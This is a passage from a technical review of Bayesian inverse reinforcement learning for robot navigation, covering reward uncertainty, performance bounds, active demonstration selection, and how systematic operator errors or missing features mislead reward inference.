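In the experiment, a person steered a simulated ground vehicle through part of a virtual village that had grass and asphalt but no mud, and stayed almost entirely on asphalt. The robot then had to cross three areas with mud. The baseline, maximum entropy IRL, had no data about mud, so it left the weight of mud at its initial value of 0. Grass had a weight of $-0.30$, so the baseline preferred mud to grass.

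The results are averages over five runs per scenario. The paper gives no unit for path length:

| Method | Share of path in mud, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, scenarios 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21% / 0% / 0% | 336 / 436 / 455 |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343 / 431 / 493 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327 / 267 / 465 |

The Bayesian robot avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. In scenario 2, this made its path over 60% longer. In scenario 3, the path with the uniform prior was slightly shorter than the baseline's, although the baseline drove through mud most of the way. With the Dirichlet prior, path length did not differ significantly from the baseline's in scenarios 1 and 3, but five runs are too few to show that the lengths are equal.

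The rule for uncertain terrain never took effect in this experiment, so these results do not test it. Ellis and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, so the entropy had to reach 0.99 for the rule to apply. With the uniform prior, the entropy was 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud, and with the Dirichlet prior it was lower, so every weight in the experiment was a posterior mean.

The robot avoided mud because the mean weight of a terrain without data lies near the middle of the allowed range, and the weight of asphalt was at the top. With the uniform prior, mud had a mean weight of $-0.69$. The plain average of the four possible weights is $-0.5$, and excluding equal weights can account for the gap between these two values. The experiment is good evidence for averaging over what unknown terrain might be like instead of leaving its weight at an arbitrary initial value, but it provides no evidence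 about whether extra caution helps.

With a slightly stricter setting of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the uniform prior, grass and mud would both have received a weight of $-2$, so the robot would have treated them as equally bad. The uncertainty about grass may come partly from the likelihood, which, as printed, omits the normalising sum and so favours high weights. This could explain why grass had a mean of $-0.26$, higher than that of mud, even though the operator avoided grass.

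The simulator also supplied perfect terrain labels, and the robot mapped each area in advance. A robot can be cautious about mud in this way only if it has a feature that detects mud.

### A hand-written reward as evidence

Ellis and colleagues took the idea of risk aversion from *Inverse Reward Design*, which starts from a hand-written reward instead of demonstrations. Suppose a designer tests a robot in a hall without groups and writes a reward with no crossing penalty. The robot would behave equally well there with any crossing penalty, so the missing penalty is not evidence that crossing a group is harmless.

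Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w$ the intended ones, and $\tilde\phi$ the feature totals that the robot produces in that environment when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$$

In the hall without groups, the number of crossings in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The intended crossing penalty therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior equals its prior. One way to approximate the posterior over the intended reward is to let the robot follow the written reward in the original environment, treat the resulting behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations, and run maximum entropy IRL on them.

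The tests used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a map with dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that inferred a posterior over rewards and planned for the worst reward sampled from it largely avoided the lava, even in a version where it had no lava detector and saw only 50 sensor values per cell.

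Lava was much harder to avoid when the software first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. This is a concern for social robots, which usually pass their sensor data through such classifiers before computing a reward.

In these tests, the robot selected the worst reward separately for each step. This is more conservative than selecting one for the whole path, but was also more robust, because a limited sample of rewards may not contain one that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and expect that it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

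### Bounding the loss of a learned policy

Before asking for more help, a robot needs to know how badly its current policy might do. Brown and Niekum give a method in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It works for any policy, including one that a designer wrote by hand:

1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior.
2. Under each reward $R_i$, compute the policy's loss, $V^*(R_i) - V^\pi(R_i)$.
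3. Sort the losses and read off the one at the 95th percentile.
4. Move slightly further up the list to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss, instead of the 950th, gives 95% confidence that the bound is high enough.

Step 4 treats the samples as independent, which MCMC samples are not, so the margin should be larger in practice.

The 95% bound compares each route with the best one under the same reward, so an unnecessary detour counts as a loss. In the new hall, going through the group loses at most 1, while going around loses 7 if the crossing penalty is 0. The probability that the penalty is 0 is 5.4%, just enough to make the detour's bound 7. By this measure, the route through the group is safer, although the worst-case rule chose the detour. The right measure depends on whether the designer is more worried about a very bad outcome or about a poor choice.

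Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. With a single demonstration, their 95th-percentile bound on the loss averaged 0.94, compared with 142.59 for an earlier bound that uses only feature totals. The earlier bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. The new bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases.

They also used it to rank three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator:

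| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound from feature totals | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps right and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The bound from feature totals ranks the safe policy last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a policy that keeps right has very different totals from the demonstration. Collisions are rare and change the totals little. The posterior, by contrast, reflects the demonstrator's steering away from cars. The bound could have the same problem in an airport, where a robot spends most of its time on open floor and only a few seconds near groups.

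All of this assumes the posterior is right. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random, setting $\beta$ to 50 often made the bound too low, while values above 1 and up to 10 worked well.

### Knowing when to stop

A bound on loss can also show when a robot has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the loss as a fraction of what a random policy $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ would lose:

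$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)}{V^*(R) - V^{\pi_{\text{rand}}}(R)}$$

The robot stops asking when the 95th-percentile bound on this fraction falls below a limit that the user sets, such as 0.3. A percentage is easier to choose than a number in unknown reward units, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the loss. In the new hall, if the crossing penalty is 8, going through the group loses 1 and choosing a route by coin toss loses 0.5 on average. The normalised loss is therefore 200%, and the robot keeps asking for demonstrations to avoid a mistake equivalent to walking one extra metre.

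Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated tasks: moving through a grid, driving, landing a spacecraft, and steering around a pit of lava to reach a goal. They compared it with two simpler rules. Under one, the robot stops asking for demonstrations when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations. Under the other, it stops when its policy predicts demonstrations that it has set aside.

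In the grid and driving tasks, the Bayesian rule almost always stopped at the right time and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that uses held-out data. The rule that stops once the policy is stable needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the Bayesian rule, but often stopped too early or too late. A policy can stop changing because the latest demonstrations all show the same behavior.

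They also ran a study in which 11 people gave demonstrations through an online interface. The table shows the share of states for which participants had to provide an action, and their rating of the final policy out of 5:

| Stopping rule | Grid: states | Grid: rating | Driving: states | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Stable policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
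| Set-aside data | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The Bayesian rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators, who started from random states. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples. The participants' demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid and 8% of the time in the driving task. In a separate simulation, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough in fewer than 5% of cases.

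### Choosing the next demonstration

If people's time is limited, the robot should ask for the demonstrations that teach it the most. A standard measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy that an answer would bring. In the new hall, the robot needs to know whether the crossing penalty is 8, because only then is the detour worthwhile. Its uncertainty about this question is 0.97 bits. The value of one more demonstration depends on where it takes place:

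| Extra length of the detour | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.14 |
| 6 m | 0.17 |
| 7 m | 0.16 |
| 30 m | 0.00 |

Of the candidate demonstrations, the most useful is one where the detour around the group adds 6 metres. An operator whose penalty for going through the group is 8 takes that detour 73% of the time, while one whose penalty is 4 takes it only 27% of the time. If the detour adds 30 metres, both operators almost always go through the group, so the robot learns almost nothing about which penalty is correct.

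Other selection rules take less computation. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner asks for the correct action in the state where the bound on the policy's loss is highest. In a grid where only a few states were informative, choosing states at random required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this rule to reach a low worst-case loss. Trinh and colleagues combined this selection rule with their stopping rule and needed about 13% fewer demonstrations than when states were chosen at random.

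Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness of this rule. A robot at the entrance of a hall may have a high potential loss because of a decision it will face later, next to a group. Asking which way to take the first step would not help with that decision.

They also show that another rule, requesting demonstrations wherever the operator's next action is hardest to predict, can get stuck. In a "jail" state where all actions are equally good, the operator chooses at random, so the robot keeps requesting demonstrations there and learns nothing useful.

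Their own method aims for a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with a posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For each state $s$ and each alternative action $a$, the method considers how much better the alternative would be than the robot's choice:

$$\max\{0,\ Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

It labels the robot's choice correct if this is zero, approximately correct if it is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and incorrect otherwise. The threshold ensures that small losses at every step add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. The robot then asks for a demonstration from the starting state that is expected to give the most information about these labels.

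Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC condition, some state offers an expected information gain of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon})^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The initial uncertainty is finite and each question removes at least this much on average, so the robot eventually meets the condition. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions.

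The limit is far too high to be useful for planning. In a hall of 1,000 cells with five actions, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about $3\times10^{14}$ demonstrations. The theorem does rule out getting stuck, an advantage over the rule that fails in the jail. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the robot knows the transition probabilities and $\beta$, and that the operator follows the noisy-choice rule exactly.

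The method performed much better in practice than the limit suggests. On random 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero loss by the 50th question, ahead of the other methods. On 8-by-8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, asking about the state with the highest loss bound worked about as well. The more elaborate method therefore seems most useful when much of the map is irrelevant to the robot's task, as is likely for a robot that always drives between the same gates and passport control.

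Choosing good questions requires a reasonably accurate posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues used AVRIL's overconfident posterior to select demonstrations on random grids, learning stalled after 10 questions, while QVIRL nearly matched the reference sampler. QVIRL also made active selection possible in a simulated spacecraft landing with continuous states, where the questions it selected clearly outperformed random ones.

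The robot can also choose the environment in which it asks for a demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner selects from a finite set of transition models. It first cycles through all of them until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then asks where the information gain is highest. After $n$ rounds, the error in transferring the reward across the set shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. For environments outside the set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the robot collects.

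Asking for a demonstration in a specific situation is much easier on a grid than in a building. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a task in which a robot learns where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot's questions were new arrangements of the objects, and software answered them so that nobody had to rearrange the table each time. A physical robot then used the learned weights in various arrangements. This appears to be the only test of these methods on a physical robot, and it did not involve navigation.

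In an airport, the equivalent question would be how to pass four people standing in a particular formation. Someone would have to arrange four people that way, or let the operator answer in a simulator. It might be more practical for the robot to compute the value of a demonstration as situations arise, and hand control to the operator when a demonstration would be useful.

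## Systematic human errors and missing features

Random joystick errors largely cancel out over many demonstrations. But if the operator makes the same mistake every time, additional demonstrations strengthen the evidence for the wrong reward.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose the operator in the two-route example steers the robot using a camera that never shows the group. The operator's true crossing penalty is 8, so the 10-metre detour would be worth taking, but the hall looks empty and the operator drives the 6-metre route three times. With $\beta = 0.5$, these three drives have likelihoods of 0.683, 0.125 and 0.002 under penalties of 0, 4 and 8. The posterior probabilities of those penalties are 0.84, 0.15 and 0.00. After ten such drives, the robot assigns a probability of 99.7% to a penalty of 0, which would mean that the operator does not mind crossing groups.

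The safeguards for an uncertain reward offer little protection here. A planner that plans for the worst 5% of the posterior still takes the detour after three walks, but only by a narrow margin, and after ten it drives through the group. The 95th-percentile bound on the policy's loss is already zero after three walks, so a robot that relies on it would stop asking for demonstrations.

A wrong list of the operator's options causes the same error. If cleaning equipment blocks the detour but the robot's map shows it as open, the operator has only one route, so the walks contain no information about the penalty. The robot still compares them with the detour and again arrives at 0.84, 0.15 and 0.00. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

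Short-sighted planning is another repeated error. In a grid example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without noticing a much better one further away. A robot that assumes noisy choice infers that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. The paper also compares robots that have the correct model of the person's irrationality with robots that assume noisy choice with $\beta = 10$. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, wrongly assuming noisy choice did far more harm than any difference between the irrationalities.

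### Preferences and irrationality

An obvious remedy is to infer people's biases along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot support this. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The robot observes only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. To keep the argument clean, they let the robot know $\pi$ perfectly, in every situation. The argument has four steps:

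1. **Every reward fits.** For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.
2. **Some useless explanations are very simple.** One could prefer simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates $p$ and $R$. But no explanation can be much shorter than $\pi$ itself, and some empty ones are hardly longer. For example, the person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless, or gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes.
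3. **Every explanation has a mirror image.** A person with the reward $-R$ who plans as badly as the original person plans well behaves identically. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs.
4. **Reasonable explanations are more complex.** They have to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is in each situation, and $\pi$ does not settle these details.

A preference for simplicity would therefore favour an empty explanation over a reasonable one, and could not tell a reward from its opposite.

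The mirror image appears in the two-route example if the robot considers $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.5$ equally likely, where a negative value means that the operator tends to pick the worse route. After three walks through the group, the penalties 0, 4 and 8 have probabilities of 0.42, 0.15 and 0.42. Both routes then have the same expected cost, so the robot has learned nothing about which one to take.

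Step 4 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with qualitative arguments, for example that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person from one occasion to the next. But step 3 does not depend on step 4, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to determine whether someone likes or dislikes crossing groups.

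People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so telling the two apart is not hopeless. They must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For navigation, some of these assumptions are quite weak. If operators prefer the shorter route through an empty hall and take it, $\beta$ cannot be negative, because a negative $\beta$ would make them go the long way round.

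Researchers can also calibrate the model on tasks where people behave near-optimally, then use it for other tasks. Ghosal and colleagues did this by measuring $\beta$ on tasks with a known reward. The method works only if the bias carries over to the new tasks, and an operator who steers almost perfectly through an empty hall may still overlook groups of people.

The designer can also build a specific failure into the model. Suppose the model includes a 10% chance that the camera hides the group on all of an operator's walks. After three walks through the group, the posterior probability of a zero penalty is 0.73, and the other two penalties have probabilities of 0.19 and 0.07. The probability of a zero penalty never rises above about 0.83, however many more such walks follow. The designer has to choose the 10% figure because the robot cannot tell from the walks whether the operator saw anyone.

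Other evidence can settle that question. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but knowing how she reached her decision would distinguish them. A robot cannot inspect an operator's reasoning, but it can save the camera images. If the group never appeared on the screen, the robot should not count the walk as evidence about groups.

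### How accurate the model of the operator has to be

Some assumptions about the operator are unavoidable, and they will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in them are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. They ask when the inferred reward is certain to have the same best policies as the true one, and when it is certain to rank all policies in the same order:

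| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator never errs | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are the most common | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule | A wrong weight on randomness |

With the noisy-choice model, the robot can thus still find the best policy despite some systematic human errors. Suppose an operator with a true penalty of 8 overlooks the group on 30% of walks and then acts as if the penalty were zero. The detour rate falls from 88% to 65%. If the robot allows any penalty value, it infers 5.3 and still takes the detour, as the theorem guarantees. It would drive through the group only if the operator overlooked the group on more than half of the walks.

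The guarantee covers only the hall where the operator gave the demonstrations. In the hall where the detour around the group adds 7 metres, a robot with the true penalty of 8 would take the detour, but one with the inferred penalty of 5.3 would go through the group.

Tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ has the same limit. If the robot assumes 0.1 instead of 0.5, a detour rate of 88% implies a penalty of 24 instead of 8. The robot still ranks the two routes in the same order in this hall, but elsewhere it would accept detours three times too long. It can avoid this by also inferring the cost per metre from halls with detours of different lengths, because a wrong $\beta$ then scales the penalty and the cost per metre equally.

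None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Nearly correct values need not give nearly correct rankings of policies, though Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that they would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. It proves that any error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, rules out an upper bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards.

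The shaping terms described in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show how this happens. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the true value is 0.91. Crossing a cell with a potential of 50 then incurs a net penalty of 0.5, and crossing one with a potential of 1,000 incurs a penalty of 10. The demonstrations do not limit the potential, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

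This is a serious problem for a reward with a separate number for each cell, and probably for one from a large neural network. It matters much less for a reward with a few weights, which usually cannot express a bonus for an arbitrary patch of floor. In the airport example with 4 steps through the group and 7 around it, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 only lowers the break-even penalty from 1.98 to 1.89. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

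They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including noisy choice, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward almost to the opposite end of their distance scale. The practical effect on a robot may be small. In the two-route example, penalties of 3.99 and 4.01 produce detour rates of 49.9% and 50.1% but rank the routes in opposite order, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. Yet choosing the wrong route is only as bad as travelling one extra centimetre. The distance is large because the measure rescales all rewards to the same size, so a faint preference counts as much as a strong one.

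Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but these biases are adversarial, chosen to do as much damage as possible. Under further assumptions, they prove that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They also check their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

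Skalse and Abate object to those assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. Another is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Hong and colleagues leave open how often this holds.

The two-route example suggests that the second assumption is a bigger problem for more consistent operators. Raising the observed detour rate from 88% to 89% raises the inferred penalty by 0.2, but raising it from 98% to 99% raises the penalty by 1.4. The likelihood is nearly flat when the operator almost always makes the same choice, so a small error in the model has a large effect on the inferred penalty.

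### Features the robot does not have

A short list of features limits the damage from shaping, but the list may omit something the operator cares about. Bobu and colleagues' method infers $\beta$ along with the reward and can sometimes detect the omission. It compares weight vectors of length 1 at nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. If low values of $\beta$ are the most probable for every vector, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. A low $\beta$ also means the robot learns little from the demonstration.

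They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop.

| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
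| Keep it away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| Keep it away from your body, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence in avoiding the laptop |
| Keep it close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, right weights from all 12 together |

In the third test, some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so avoiding the laptop was a convincing but wrong explanation for them. The fourth test was difficult because the best path under the robot's feature drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like an error.

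Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for people who push the arm during a task. It estimates $\beta$ from whether the push was an efficient way to change the features in the robot's model. In a study with 12 participants, the method significantly reduced errors when the model lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also noticed less unintended learning.

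Neither experiment involved navigation, but the two-route example can show what the method would do there. Suppose the robot knows only path length and crossings, and considers $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 equally likely. It faces three operators:

- The first avoids walking in front of a monitor. There are no groups. In ten walks where the short route passes a monitor, this operator takes the long route nine times, and in ten walks without a monitor, once.
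- The second also avoids monitors, but a group always stands in front of them. This operator takes the long route on nine of ten walks.
- The third never sees the group and drives through it ten times.

| Operator | Inferred crossing penalty | Probability of the lowest $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a monitor | No evidence | Over 99.9% |
| Avoids a monitor behind a group | 8, with probability 95% | 8% |
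| Does not see the group | 0, with probability 99.7% | 0.6% |

The lowest $\beta$ had a prior probability of 33%, so only the first operator sets off the alarm. The second operator teaches the robot to avoid groups, so the robot will block people's view of the monitor in a hall where there is no group. The third operator's demonstrations produce the most confident estimate, but the estimated penalty is completely wrong.

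Even a justified alarm does not identify the cause. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. But the recordings can contain more information than the estimate of $\beta$. The first operator takes the long route almost only when there is a monitor, whereas a careless operator would take it about equally often in both halls. A designer could probably guess what is missing by looking at where the surprising detours occur.

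Adding many features in advance enlarges the set of possible rewards, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the data for the wrong reason. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem that only more numerous and more varied demonstrations can reduce.

### Wrong beliefs about how the robot moves

An operator may care about all the right things and still misjudge the robot's movements. Wei and colleagues infer the reward, with parameters $\theta_1$, together with the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, with parameters $\theta_2$. They look for the parameters that maximise the average over the recorded steps of

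$$\log \pi(a \mid s;\, \theta_1, \theta_2) + \lambda \log \hat{P}_{\theta_2}(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first term is high if someone with this reward and these beliefs would take the recorded actions. The second is high if the beliefs correctly predict what happened next. The constant $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the designer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are.

Suppose an operator stops half a metre from people, either by choice or because they aimed for a full metre and braked too late. If $\lambda$ is large, the method must attribute the distance to the operator's preference. A small $\lambda$ also allows mistaken beliefs as an explanation, but they can then explain almost any behaviour, so $\lambda$ acts as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions.

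Demonstrations at different speeds would help distinguish an operator who misjudges braking distance from one who is content to stop half a metre away. Suppose the first operator aims to stop at 1 metre but underestimates braking distance by a fixed percentage and stops at 0.5. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed this operator would overshoot by a quarter as much and stop at about 0.88 metres. The second operator would still stop at 0.5.

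Wei and colleagues show the effect of $\lambda$ on a 5-by-5 grid where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the method inferred beliefs that included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and gave the true goal a probability of 0.21. The probability was 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.41 with $\lambda = 10$. The usual approach, which estimates the dynamics first and the reward afterwards, gave 0.36.

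The robustness in their title comes from a large $\lambda$. The inferred dynamics must then match the recordings, but where there are no recordings, training makes them as unfavourable as possible to the robot's policy. The robot therefore learns to do well even if unfamiliar situations turn out badly. In simulations of three walking machines, each with three data sets and ten expert demonstrations, the two versions of the method outperformed the competing methods in six of the nine cases.

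This is good evidence of robustness to limited data, but not to mistaken operators, because none of these demonstrators had wrong beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work. They also compute only a MAP estimate, so the robot would have no measure of uncertainty about whether the operator's preferences or beliefs explain their behavior.

### Which failures a robot can detect

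A robot can notice a problem if the demonstrations conflict with each other or with every reward it can represent. If they fit a wrong reward well, it needs other information:

| Failure | Can the recordings reveal it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteady steering | Yes, repeated walks differ | More walks |
| Missing feature that varies independently | Yes, $\beta$ is low and the surprises cluster | A look at where they cluster |
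| Missing feature that always accompanies a known one | No | Demonstrations with only one of the two |
| Misjudged braking distance | Only if the speed varies | Demonstrations at several speeds |
| Detour that was closed to the operator | No | An up-to-date map |
| Group that the operator never saw | No | The operator's camera images |

The last answer is slightly too pessimistic, since a person who knowingly drives the robot between people who are talking would probably slow down first. The robot could treat a crossing at full speed as a sign that the operator saw nobody, but only if its designer had built this assumption into its model. A second operator would also help, as long as they used a different camera.
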